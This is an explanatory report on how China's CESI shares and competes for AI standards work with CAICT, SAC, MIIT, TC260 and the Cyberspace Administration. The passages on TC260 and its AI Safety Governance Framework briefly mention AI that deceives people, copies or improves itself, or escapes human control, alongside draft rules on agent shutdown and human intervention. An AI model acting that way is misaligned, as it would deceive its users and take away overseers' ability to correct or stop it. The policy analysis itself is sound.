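# How CESI works with and competes against China's other AI standards and safety bodies

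## What is CESI, and who decides on AI standards in China?

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) is a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). It runs the secretariats of the national committees that write most of China's standards for artificial intelligence and cybersecurity. A standard is a published document that sets common terms, technical requirements or test methods for companies and regulators. Most Chinese AI standards are formally voluntary. But Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) argued in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* that China's policy-oriented standards work much like regulation, because they fill in the details of higher-level laws and give auditors criteria for checking companies.

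CESI shares the work on AI standards and safety with several other bodies and competes with some of them. The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) approves national standards. MIIT has a second institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which runs a newer AI standards committee. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, guides the committee that writes security standards for generative AI. Universities and laboratories study the risks of the most advanced systems, and a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) represents the country in AI safety exchanges.

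CESI dates from 1963. According to *China Electronics Standardization institute(CESI)*, a short profile on the website of UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, the institute began by writing individual standards and later added testing, calibration, certification, training and industry research. CESI is legally a "public institution". A translators' note to MIIT's *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024) explains that a government department creates and leads such a body and usually pays for some or all of it, but the body is not a government agency and its employees are not civil servants.

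In 2018 Ding and colleagues called CESI the main player in Chinese standards for information and communications technology. That January it oversaw a white paper on AI standards by more than 30 companies, universities and other organisations. In April one of its vice presidents, Sun Wenlong, led the Chinese delegation to the first meeting of ISO/IEC SC 42, the international committee for AI standards. The Seconded European Standardization Expert in China (SESEC) is a project that reports on Chinese standards to European readers. According to its *Who is who in the Chinese standardization*, CESI runs 17 national technical committees and 14 working groups, which correspond to 55 international committees and subcommittees. CESI cannot approve standards, and its influence comes from running the committees.

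### What a secretariat does

A standards committee brings together people from companies, universities, institutes and agencies to agree on drafts. Its secretariat manages the projects, meetings and paperwork. The institute that hosts the secretariat pays much of the cost. The host must list the staff, yearly funds and offices it provides on the Beijing Administration for Market Regulation's form about support for secretariats, the *秘书处承担单位在人员、经费及办公条件等方面的支持情况表*. The funds pay for meetings, international work, and the tests and experiments that a national standard needs.

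The host gets a lot in return. For example, outside AI, a marine surveying subcommittee's secretariat rules (海洋标委会调查技术分会, *全国海洋标准化技术委员会海洋调查技术与方法分技术委员会秘书处工作细则*) say that the host institute manages the secretariat, includes its work in the institute's own plan, and nominates the secretary-general. SAC makes the final decision on the appointment. CESI's position in its main committee looks similar, since one of CESI's vice presidents is the secretary-general.

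The formal tasks belong to the committee as a whole. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR), which runs SAC, brought its *Administrative Measures for National Standards* (2022) into force in March 2023. These rules let a committee assess proposals, set up drafting groups and process comments. But a committee of a hundred or so members can hardly do all this in full session, and whoever prepares the committee's work has some control over it.

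A proposal usually passes through the committee before SAC sees it, so an early judgement that the idea is premature or overlaps with another standard can stop it or send it back. Companies in the drafting group bring their own products and test methods, which tend to become the starting point for the draft. *Analysis of the National Standards Management System and Mechanism* (Che, Du and Pang, 2024), a guide from the China National Institute of Standardization, explains that the drafting group accepts each comment, accepts it in part, or rejects it with reasons. A secretariat that manages this process can see early which objections are likely to hold up a draft.

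Countries compete for secretariats. Ding and colleagues reported that the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) won a hotly contested election for the secretariat of ISO/IEC SC 42. They explained that international committees often lack the staff or technical expertise to manage everything themselves, so the secretariat ends up guiding them.

### Kinds of standard, and how one gets approved

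The code in front of a national standard's number shows how binding it is. GB marks a mandatory standard. SAMR reserves these for matters such as health, safety, national security and the basic needs of economic and social management, and nobody may make, sell, import or provide a product or service that fails one. GB/T marks a voluntary standard, and GB/Z marks a guidance document for technology that is still developing.

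Below the national level, a ministry can issue sector standards for its own industry, and SAC registers them. Industry bodies issue association standards. For example, the China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) issues standards under the code T/CESA. Its *28项团体标准编号、名称、主要内容等一览表* (2026) lists 28 of them, including one for AI "supernode" servers and another for the functions of large models in government offices. SAMR's rules allow an association standard to be converted into a national one if it works well and deserves nationwide use.

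A voluntary national standard takes this route, by SAMR's rules and the account that Che and colleagues give of them:

1. **Proposal.** Anyone, even a private citizen, may suggest a standard. The committee considers whether it is necessary and feasible, and the full membership votes on the application. The ministry or industry association in charge of the committee reviews it and the application then goes to SAC.
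2. **Project approval.** SAC has a specialist review body assess the application and invites public comments, generally for at least 30 days. It then issues a project plan or refuses with reasons.
3. **Drafting.** The committee forms a drafting group and registers it with SAC. From the project plan to the submission of a finished text, the group generally has 18 months, with one possible extension of six.
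4. **Comments.** The public gets at least 60 days as a rule, and the draft also goes to every committee member.
5. **Technical review.** The committee debates the draft at a meeting, in person or online. Review by correspondence is no longer an option. Members who helped write the draft still take part and vote.
6. **Publication.** The ministry or association checks the text again, and SAC has it examined, approves it, numbers it and publishes it.

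Mandatory standards follow a similar process, but different bodies run it. The responsible ministry proposes the standard and organises the drafting, comments and technical review. It may ask a committee to help, but Che and colleagues regard that help as technical advice rather than delegated lawmaking. The State Council, China's cabinet, usually authorises SAC to approve the standard but can also approve it itself. This process now covers AI. The first of the 29 mandatory standards planned in SAC's *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026) would set basic safety requirements for applications of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy.

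SAC seems unlikely to reopen many technical choices when it approves a voluntary standard. Che and colleagues write that the final check concentrates on procedure, wording and consistency with other documents, although SAMR's rules also list technical soundness. SAMR also approves many standards at once, including 323 voluntary standards in a single notice of 30 July 2026, *关于批准发布《船用外螺纹青铜截止阀》等323项推荐性国家标准和7项推荐性国家标准修改单的公告* (2026).

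The deadlines push decisions even earlier. Che and colleagues advise committees to finish technical comparisons and tests before applying for a project, because the 18-month deadline leaves little time for them afterwards. This favours an institute with laboratories and permanent staff, and CESI has a testing business and holds the secretariat.

Guidance documents deserve more attention than their status suggests. In *Summary of China’s SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* (2026), the European project SESEC observed that GB/Z documents used to attract little notice but increasingly serve as stepping stones to formal national standards, and that they may later support conditions for market access. It cited two examples that SAC had promoted at an official press conference: GB/Z 177-2026, which grades the intelligence of devices such as phones and cars, and GB/Z 185-2026, on how AI agents connect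 with one another. SESEC didn't count how many guidance documents have become formal standards, so this is an informed reading of a trend. It is consistent with CESI's *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025), in which 19 of the large-model projects carry the letter Z for guidance. If SESEC is right, a company that waits for the binding version will miss the stage at which the main choices are open.

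### Two lines of authority

CESI answers to both SAC and MIIT. SAC decides whether a national standards project goes ahead and whether the finished text becomes a standard. MIIT oversees both CESI and the committee that most of CESI's AI work goes through. This arrangement is common. Che and colleagues estimate that SAC has entrusted about two thirds of national committees to ministries or industry associations, partly to keep national standards in line with each industry's policy.

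TC28 is the national committee for information technology. In March 2020, SAC approved TC28's AI subcommittee, SC42, which mirrors the international ISO/IEC SC 42 and has its secretariat at CESI. According to SESEC, MIIT administers TC28 and guides it jointly with SAC.

TC28's renewal on 29 May 2026 involved both lines of authority. SESEC's *SAC/TC 28 Announces New Term at 2026 First Standards Week* (2026) lists Xiong Jijun, a vice minister of MIIT, as chair of the new 114-member committee; Liu Hongsheng, who heads SAC's department for standards technology, as a vice chair; and Liu Xiangang, a vice president of CESI, as secretary-general. Liu Hongsheng read out SAMR's approval of the renewal, which kept CESI as the secretariat, and Liu Xiangang presented the 2026 work plan and the list of priority standards.

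The speeches differed a little in emphasis. SAC's head, Deng Zhiyong, asked for stronger standards on AI, cloud computing and the governance of harmful content, and for mutual recognition with the EU and the Belt and Road countries. Xiong wanted standards to follow the development of industry and companies to lead the important ones. Both called for more research before formal standards work begins. These differences don't amount to a dispute. Under SAMR's rules, SAC organises talks when a standard crosses departmental lines or causes a serious dispute, and a State Council mechanism settles any issues the talks don't resolve.

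In practice, CESI needs both MIIT and SAC. MIIT reviews applications and final texts and can block them before they reach SAC, and SAC can reject what MIIT sends. MIIT probably has more influence over CESI's day-to-day priorities, since it supervises the institute and an MIIT vice minister chairs the committee.

### The General Group and the 2024 guidelines

Many committees besides TC28 deal with AI, including those for cybersecurity, data, robots, medical devices and finance. SAC set up the National AI Standardization General Group in 2018 to coordinate them, following the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. According to SESEC (2025), the group plans the national system of AI standards, decides which committee handles which technical content, and arranges how basic standards feed into industry-specific ones.

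CESI has a leading role in this group. When the group met in July 2025, CESI's president, Yang Xudong, delivered the national work report on its behalf. CESI's *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* (2021) states that CESI leads the AI standards system and relies on the General Group to bring in companies, universities and users. SESEC's directory also lists CESI as secretariat of several SAC-led national working groups, including one on AI, which is very likely the same body. CESI therefore helps set the boundaries between committees and also runs some of them.

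The current plan for the system is the 2024 guidelines, which MIIT issued with CAC, SAC and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. They sort AI standards into seven groups, from basic terms and chips to industrial uses, with safety and governance last. An earlier version, SAC's *Guidelines for the Construction of a National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2020), listed SAC first and MIIT last among five agencies, whereas the 2024 guidelines list MIIT first. The agency listed first on a joint document usually led the work, so the change suggests that MIIT has taken over the planning.

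MIIT and its partners set 2026 targets of more than 50 new national and sector standards and participation in at least 20 international ones. In August 2026, MIIT vice minister Xin Guobin put the total at nearly 200 key standards. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports this figure without a breakdown. It is a running total, whereas the target covered only new standards, and Xin may have included association standards or unfinished drafts.

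According to SESEC's account of the work report, China had published 52 AI standards as of July 2025, 27 national and 25 sector. Another 20 national and 127 sector standards were in development, bringing the total to 199. Counting drafts, then, China already had "nearly 200" standards a year before Xin spoke. China has far exceeded its target of 50 if Xin counted only finished national and sector standards, but if the figure includes drafts, it doesn't show whether China has met the target.

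The international target is easier to meet because it requires only participation. According to CESI's 2025 report, China has led nine standards in ISO/IEC SC 42, six of which have been published, and 96 of the 100 standards from one group on AI and multimedia at the International Telecommunication Union.

TC260, another standards committee, writes national cybersecurity standards under CAC's guidance, and its secretariat is also at CESI, according to ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025). MIIT chose CAICT as the secretariat of its own AI standards committee, MIIT/TC1, in the committee's founding plan, *工业和信息化部人工智能标准化技术委员会筹建方案*.

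| Body | Answers to | Role in AI committees | What it can issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | SAMR | Sets up national committees; supplies a vice chair of TC28 | GB/T and GB/Z standards; GB standards when the State Council authorises it |
| MIIT | State Council | Supplies the chair of TC28; oversees MIIT/TC1 | Sector standards; proposals and drafts for GB standards |
| CAC | Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission | Guides TC260 | Regulations and policies on cybersecurity and online content |
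| CESI | MIIT | Secretariat of TC28, SC42 and TC260 | Drafts, test results and certificates; no national or sector standards |
| CAICT | MIIT | Secretariat of MIIT/TC1 | Drafts and research; no national or sector standards |
| General Group | SAC | Divides work among committees | Plans for the standards system; no standards |

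## How do CESI and CAICT divide AI standards work, and where do they compete?

CESI works mainly on national standards, which need SAC's approval, and CAICT works mainly on sector standards, which MIIT issues itself. They therefore divide the work more by type of standard than by subject. Both have projects on large models, AI agents, computing hardware and robots, and each runs tests based on its own standards.

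### How drafts reach each committee

CESI works on AI standards mainly through SC42. In July 2025 the committee had 27 working groups, 62 expert members and 602 enterprise members, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). Twelve of the groups dated from 2024, and ten of these cover industrial applications. CESI also manages some sector standards directly. The consultation draft of MIIT's plan for new sector standards, *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025), lists CESI itself as the responsible body for 11 AI projects and a committee for others.

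CAICT works through several bodies. MIIT/TC1 began in December 2024 with 41 members, including people from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, TechNode reported. AIIA, an older industry alliance whose secretariat CAICT runs, had 1,102 members and 36 working groups, 15 of them for industries such as finance, medicine and energy, according to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024). MIIT/TC1 also works with TC602, which the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA) set up in 2018 to do research ahead of formal standards.

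A draft on this side usually starts as a technical specification in an AIIA working group or as an early paper in TC602. Once mature, it either goes to MIIT/TC1 as a candidate sector standard or becomes a CCSA association standard, according to SESEC's *AIIA Partners with MIIT/TC01 and CCSA/TC602 to Advance AI Standardization* (2026). TC602 and MIIT/TC1 coordinate their preliminary reviews, and CCSA's chairman, Wen Ku, described a "clear division of responsibilities" between them, according to SESEC's *CCSA/TC602 and MIIT/TC1 Deepen Collaboration for AI Standards and its Applications* (2025). One of MIIT/TC1's working groups then reviews the draft, and MIIT approves it.

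Project titles suggest that this works in practice. In November 2024 AIIA was working on specifications for a research literature assistant, for software that speeds up large models on edge devices, and for training and inference frameworks on computing clusters. Four months later, three projects with almost the same titles appeared in MIIT's plan under MIIT/TC1, with CAICT as the first drafter of each. The subjects clearly carried over, though the text may have changed.

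This route is also quick. Every project in MIIT's plan has 12 months, compared with the usual 18 for a voluntary national standard. CESI can match that pace with GB/Z guidance documents. SESEC reported that SC42 and 14 other committees planned to finish three of these, on industrial AI models, within nine months.

### Overlapping remits

MIIT's founding plan for MIIT/TC1 covers five areas:

- **Common foundations:** terminology, testing, reference architectures and operations.
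- **Basic support:** datasets, hardware and software platforms.
- **Models:** general-purpose and industry-specific large models.
- **Management:** guides to using large models, and measures of how maturely organisations apply them.
- **Safety and governance:** risk, ethics, data security and information security.

SC42's stated scope covers basic standards, technology, risk management, trustworthiness, governance, products and applications. It doesn't list data or ethics separately, but SC42 has several dataset projects, and ethics fits easily under governance. It's hard to think of an AI standard that would clearly fall within only one committee's remit. The founding plan doesn't mention SC42 or CESI, or explain how the two committees should divide their work.

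CESI comes closer to setting out a division of labour in its July 2025 work report. It assigns "key technologies", such as multimodal models, agents and AI in robots, to TC28 and MIIT/TC1 jointly. TC28 alone is responsible for basic software, compatibility between hardware and software, and AI trustworthiness, and it leads on industry applications. But this is CESI's own account, and it gives MIIT/TC1, which is CAICT's committee, a share of only one area. MIIT/TC1 describes its work more broadly. Its secretary-general, Wei Kai, told the committee's December 2025 plenary that its guidelines covered 11 key areas, including hardware-software co-design, according to SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025*.

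The March 2025 plan shows the overlap in individual projects. Each sector standard carries an industry code, which reflects the industry each institute traditionally serves. CESI's 11 projects carry SJ, for electronics, and MIIT/TC1's 27 AI projects carry YD, for communications. But the codes are a poor guide to a project's subject. CESI's projects include customer-service models and the carbon emissions of training, while MIIT/TC1's include AI-based software testing and, in a separate list on humanoid robots, a specification for dexterous robot hands.

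Some of the projects nearly duplicate each other. One CESI project grades how open an open-source large model is, and an MIIT/TC1 project covers the maturity of open-source large models. Alibaba Cloud is helping to draft both. CAICT is a main drafter of all 27 of its committee's AI projects but none of CESI's 11. CESI is a main drafter of all its own projects and one of CAICT's, on platforms for developing agents.

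### Why the totals don't compare

The published figures count different things, so they don't show which body is ahead. SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) put the national AI framework at 280 planned standards in July 2025 (83 national and 197 sector). By December it had grown to 344 (136 national and 208 sector). MIIT/TC1 reported more than 800 member organisations that month. By April 2026 it had more than 1,000 members, had issued 23 sector standards and was preparing 261 more, according to SESEC.

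The 344 figure comes from a national plan that SC42 drew up with the General Group. The plan's sector standards probably include some of MIIT/TC1's own, so adding the two totals would count some projects twice. MIIT/TC1's total of 261 also includes ideas at the research stage, some of which may never become formal projects.

The July 2025 figures for CESI's side are also inconsistent. SESEC's report on the SC42 plenary lists 83 national and 53 sector standards as published. SESEC's December report also gives 83 national standards for that month, but as part of the planned framework. According to SESEC, the working groups' presentations covered only 43 published standards. The plenary report's two figures add up to 136, which is the number of *national* standards in the December framework. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have mislabelled a figure.

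Membership is a little easier to compare. MIIT/TC1's 1,000 organisations are roughly the counterpart of SC42's 602 enterprise members, although the figures are nine months apart. The 41 people on MIIT/TC1 at its founding are the counterpart of SC42's 62 experts. MIIT/TC1 has clearly grown fast, but a long membership list mainly shows that companies want to take part.

### Embodied intelligence

Embodied intelligence means AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world. CESI and CAICT both made it a priority, and for a while they seem to have divided the work neatly, with CESI handling data and CAICT handling testing. Two sector projects from 2024 fit this division. CESI's project (2024-1326T-SJ) is a specification for collecting robot data, and MIIT/TC1's (2024-1328T-YD) is a method for benchmark testing.

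CAICT moved quickly. By the end of 2025 its benchmark standard was ready for final approval, and the group had started a matching project in Study Group 21 of ITU-T, the standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union. SESEC reported that CAICT ran a first round of tests, called EAI Bench, on products from six companies, using nine real-world scenarios and seven types of robot body. This was only a pilot, but it gave CAICT practical experience before MIIT published the standard.

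CESI's work on embodied intelligence extends beyond data. It released a benchmark, EIbench 1.0, and by early 2026 it had led or managed 12 national and sector projects on embodied intelligence, according to SESEC's *China’s First Standards System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026 TC28 created a working group on the subject, WG 41, directly under the parent committee. SESEC reported that one of the four drafts at the group's first session covers general performance requirements and test methods for embodied intelligence, which is very close to the subject of MIIT/TC1's benchmark standard.

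SC42 has also worked on subjects assigned to MIIT/TC1. MIIT's March 2025 plan gave MIIT/TC1 projects on training grounds, training data and intelligence grading for humanoid robots. SC42 later started a national guidance document on building training grounds. By December 2025, SC42's own grading scheme for embodied intelligence had levels from L0 to L5, but two months later SESEC listed that project as cancelled. SESEC gave no reason, so the cancellation isn't good evidence that SC42 lost the subject to MIIT/TC1.

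MIIT then set up a separate committee, MIIT/TC08, on 26 December 2025 to write sector standards for humanoid robots and embodied intelligence, rather than giving the field to either institute. The Chinese Institute of Electronics runs the secretariat, and CESI and CAICT each supply a deputy secretary-general, according to SESEC's *MIIT Establishes New Technical Committee for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence* (2026). CESI's experts also co-chair the committee's group on brain-inspired and intelligent computing. TC08 gives the two institutes a place to coordinate, but it also adds another committee to a crowded field.

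CESI still gets sector standards approved in this area. In November 2026 MIIT approved 274 sector standards across all industries, including one that sets requirements for systems that generate data for embodied intelligence (TMTPost, *工信部批准《人工智能 关键基础技术 具身智能数据生成系统技术要求》等274项行业标准*). That standard matches a CESI project in the March 2025 plan, so MIIT didn't reserve sector standards on robots for MIIT/TC08 or CAICT.

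### Competing tests

A standard is more useful to an institute that can also test companies against it. CESI and CAICT have built similar services:

| Subject of the test | CESI and SC42 | CAICT and AIIA |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | LMBench | Fangsheng |
| AI hardware and software | AISBench, aiconntest | AI SHPerf |
| Embodied intelligence | EIbench | EAI Bench |
| Companies' use of AI | AIMM | Planned method for assessing large-model applications |

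By July 2025 CESI had used LMBench to evaluate models for ten organisations, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, and had turned the results into a whitelist. CESI was also helping state-owned companies such as Sinopec and State Grid choose base models. A developer that wants to sell to those companies has good reason to take CESI's test, even though the standards behind it are voluntary.

CAICT's alliance had a large testing operation even earlier. In November 2024, Fangsheng had 260 datasets with 5.5 million test items and a pool of more than 60 models, according to SESEC. A buyer can't tell from these figures whether Fangsheng or LMBench better predicts how a model will perform at work.

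CESI tests hardware to help Chinese chips and software from different suppliers work together. Its work report describes this goal as a response to the dominance of Nvidia chips used with the TensorFlow and PyTorch software frameworks. For 2026, SC42 planned to set up a test bed for checking products against its compatibility standards and to improve aiconntest, CESI's open-source platform for testing whether AI products work together. AIIA had already released a first version of its AI SHPerf tool in 2024 and begun more than ten standards on compatibility and related subjects.

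CESI's enterprise maturity model, AIMM, applies the same approach to whole companies, assessing their AI strategy, resources, applications, management and efficiency. It became a national standards project in October 2025, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among its leaders, and SESEC thinks it could become an important benchmark of companies' market position. But MIIT/TC1's March 2025 projects include a method for assessing how maturely organisations apply large models, which Huawei and Alibaba Cloud are also helping to draft. The biggest companies seem to have decided to join both institutes' projects and see which ones catch on.

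### Different international routes

The two institutes overlap less abroad. In December 2025 SC42 had more than 100 experts registered in its international counterpart, ISO/IEC SC 42. Chinese experts chaired two of the international committee's five working groups, the ones on data and on computational methods. By SESEC's count, they were also leading development of five standards.

CAICT works mainly through the ITU. SESEC reported that members at an ITU-T meeting in Rennes in April 2024 approved six new CAICT-led projects, on subjects including model benchmarks, agents and AI-written code.

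China has led more standards in ITU than in ISO/IEC, but it faces less competition there. In the ITU-T group where China led 96 of 100 standards, South Korea led three and Brazil one, according to CESI's work report. In ISO/IEC SC 42, EU countries led 31 of 81 standards, China nine and the United States eight. A Chinese proposal in SC 42 faces many more rival drafts and critics, so foreign companies and regulators may take a finished standard more seriously.

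In November 2026, CESI vice president Fan Kefeng discussed ISO/IEC 5259-4, a China-led standard on data quality, at a press conference held by SAMR, SAC's parent agency. He said that EU bodies had adopted it as an important technical reference for assessing AI compliance. If he is right, this is a real success for the ISO/IEC route, though a technical reference is weaker than a legal requirement.

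Neither institute keeps strictly to its own route. SC42's plans for 2026 include closer ties with ITU-T, and CAICT's alliance has also taken work to the engineers' association IEEE. In July 2026 CESI hosted an international forum on AI standards in Shanghai, according to SESEC's *International Forum on AI Standardization Convened at WAIC 2026 in Shanghai* (2026). Attendees included MIIT vice minister Ke Jixin and the European standards body CEN. Work on global guidelines for industrial embodied intelligence also began, apparently at the same forum, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global guidelines on industrial embodied intelligence drafting begins* (2026).

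### How much of this is rivalry?

Most of the claims of rivalry come from SESEC, whose wording grew stronger within a few months. After MIIT/TC1's plenary on 31 December 2025, SESEC suggested that there could be more dynamic interaction with SC42, "and possibly competition". In its article on MIIT/TC08, SESEC stated that MIIT/TC1 had created competition and speculated that the new committee would complicate it. By April 2026, SESEC was writing of an "intensifying AI standards race within China".

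SESEC is a well-placed observer because its staff follow these committees closely, but none of these articles describes a blocked project or a public dispute between CESI and CAICT. The institutes' overlapping remits, similar projects and paired tests are documented, while the claim that each is trying to beat the other is a reasonable inference from those facts.

There is also solid evidence of cooperation. On 8 April 2026 CESI held a symposium on international AI standards for more than 30 leaders and experts, with officials from MIIT, SAMR and the Ministry of Commerce. CAICT reported on ITU, Huawei on ISO/IEC SC 42 and Alibaba on the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026). Their topics matched the usual international division of labour, and CESI presented the overall strategy.

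In June CAICT joined CESI, Huawei and others in reviewing GB/Z 177-2026, the guidance series on device intelligence. The series already had its final number, so CAICT's presence suggests a role in promoting and extending the standards more than in writing them. The shared project on agent platforms is better evidence that the two institutes write standards together, because they have to agree on a text.

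CESI and CAICT are not equally represented on each other's committees. CESI describes itself as a vice-chair organisation of MIIT's AI committee. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists 114 members of TC28. Four other institutes linked to MIIT have seats, but CAICT does not. CAICT may still belong to SC42, which has its own members. Companies help connect the two sides. For example, Huawei's You Fang sits on TC28, MIIT/TC1 and MIIT/TC08.

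MIIT could settle the boundary between CESI and MIIT/TC1, since its science and technology department supervises all of their AI projects in the March 2025 plan, but it doesn't appear to have published a division of labour. At SC42's meeting in December 2025, an MIIT official called for standards that were "rapid, superior, and robust", according to SESEC's *SAC/SC42(Artificial Intelligence) Second Standards Week in December 2025*. A week later, MIIT's chief engineer, Xie Shaofeng, told MIIT/TC1 that standards work should be "fast, superior, and strong". These are almost certainly two translations of the same slogan, so MIIT gave both committees the same instruction.

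The news from autumn 2026 didn't clarify how CESI and CAICT divide the work either. The November approvals included both electronics and communications standards. A week later, SAMR said it was working with MIIT and other ministries on AI standards in ISO and IEC, where China was leading 78 projects (Wang, 2026, *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准*). That statement covers coordination between SAMR and MIIT, but not which of MIIT's two institutes should do what.

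MIIT may see some advantage in this arrangement. National standards give its work wider authority, while MIIT/TC1 gives the ministry a faster channel that it controls. Having two institutes also lets MIIT compare drafts and tests before it commits to one. The burden falls mainly on companies, which may have to send experts to both institutes and have the same product tested twice.

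## Who controls AI safety standards: CESI, TC260 or the Cyberspace Administration?

TC260, the cybersecurity committee, is formally a SAC committee with its secretariat at CESI, but *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as an organisation under CAC. Both descriptions are partly right, because SAC approves the committee's standards, CESI does the daily work, and CAC seems to have the most say over what the committee works on.

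### Who runs TC260

Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of CAC, chairs TC260, according to SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). SESEC's *SAC/TC260 2nd Standardization Week 2025 Held in Kunming* lists Yang Xudong as the committee's secretary-general. Yang is also CESI's president, whereas TC28's secretary-general is a CESI vice president.

CESI still held TC260's secretariat in spring 2026, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), which announced the committee's latest major document that September, mentions no reorganisation.

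SAC is involved mainly at the start and end of each project. In February 2026, for example, it issued a programme of voluntary standards, and TC260's secretariat then announced the seven that concerned cybersecurity, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued Notice recommending 7 national standards*. Six of the seven revised existing standards.

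A scheme for labelling internet-connected cameras shows how CAC and CESI work together. CAC chose the subject, and TC260's secretariat produced the first technical text. In November 2025 CAC published draft rules for a cybersecurity label on connected products, starting with consumer cameras. In March 2026 the secretariat issued a draft "practice guide" with the security requirements that testers would use. SESEC reported that by the end of that month or soon after, a TC260 working group was considering a proposal for a national standard that built on the guide.

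Practice guides, which rank below national standards, give CESI some discretion because the secretariat organises and publishes them itself. The secretariat's *人工智能应用安全指引 总则* (2026), a draft guide to securing AI applications, lists CESI first among more than 20 drafting organisations and CAC's data and technology centre thirteenth. The order suggests that CESI led the writing, though it doesn't show who picked the topic.

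CESI doesn't lead WG9, the working group on AI security that TC260 set up in spring 2026. Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, leads the group, which has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. However, a CESI researcher, Lin Ning, chairs a new study group on international cybersecurity standards.

### One word for safety and security

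In English, "security" usually means protecting a system from attackers, and "safety" means keeping the system from causing harm. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both. English translations vary even for TC260's own work. Its main AI document is an "AI Safety" framework in the official English version, while SESEC calls WG9 the "AI Security" group.

TC260's older standards cover subjects such as cryptography and identity checks, but as a committee for *anquan* it can also claim biased answers, banned political content and AI systems that escape human control. SC42 approaches many of the same problems as "risk management" and "trustworthiness", and MIIT/TC1 also has safety in its remit. The word *anquan* doesn't determine which of the three committees handles which subject, so it helps to look at what each standard tests.

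The common term "controllable" is also ambiguous. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, noted that Chinese policymakers often use it to mean the state's control over AI technology. A foreign reader may take it to mean human control over a particular system.

The overlap between CESI and TC260 can also make it unclear who wrote a document. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* credits what is almost certainly the same white paper on AI safety standardisation to CESI in one place and to TC260 in another. Both citations give the date as May 2023, and the titles are nearly the same. The white paper named TC260, SC42 and the association CESA as the main bodies that had published AI safety standards.

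### How a voluntary standard gets regulatory force

CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers of public services to carry out a security assessment and file a report before launch. The rules don't set out the tests in detail, so CAC uses tests from a document written by TC260, a committee run from an MIIT institute. The document is formally voluntary, but a company that ignores it will struggle to show CAC that its model is acceptable.

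TC260 published the first full set of requirements as technical guidance in February 2024. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the tests covered bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and political control over what a model generates. In the general principles, TC260 also encouraged companies to pay attention to "long-term risks", including AI that deceives people, copies itself or improves itself, and to the use of AI for cyberattacks or for making chemical and biological weapons. But it included no tests for any of these.

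The committee then began turning the guidance into what became the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The first draft, in May 2024, left out the passage on long-term risks and misuse. Restoring the passage without adding tests would have made little practical difference, because a company could have passed the February 2024 assessment without checking whether its model could deceive anyone.

The priorities fit the regulator's. Sheehan and Singer argue that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs as secondary concerns.

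CAC is now also using mandatory standards. WG9 discussed two in spring 2026:

- **AI agents.** CAC proposed the agent standard that SAC approved as a project in July 2026, according to the industry weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026), and China Mobile leads the drafting. The draft covers an agent's permissions, its use of tools, human intervention in high-risk operations, and emergency shutdown.
- **Human-like chatbots.** This standard would accompany CAC's interim measures on AI services that imitate human interaction. Experts disagreed about how to handle users' over-reliance on AI, the deletion of a chatbot's memories, and the protection of children. WG9's leaders expected approval in April 2027.

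Some participants objected to the agent standard because the definition of an agent was still unclear and the technology was immature. They worried that binding rules would hold back innovation, which is reasonable because an early definition could turn out to be wrong. The project went ahead anyway, which suggests that CAC can push a standard through TC260 despite doubts among the people who would have to apply it.

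### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 now covers the risks of advanced AI in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework classifies risks, pairs them with countermeasures and gives advice to companies, but it isn't a standard or a law. TC260 has updated it every September since 2024.

Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology, such as biased or poisoned training data, and those that come from how people use it. It already mentioned loss of control over advanced AI and easier access to weapons of mass destruction, a few months after the long-term risks had disappeared from the draft standard.

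Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a third category for wider effects on society, such as lost jobs and energy use. It also introduced five risk levels, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains:

1. Low
2. Moderate
3. Considerable
4. Major
5. Extremely serious

A system's level depends on where people use it, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates. TC260 left it to sector regulators to adapt this scheme to their fields. Sheehan and Singer found the scheme rather high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". That criticism is fair, because two regulators could easily place the same system at different levels.

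Version 2.0 has more on extreme risks. It recommends keeping sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and calls for "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations. These ideas are much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the tests in the generative AI standard are, but companies don't have to follow them.

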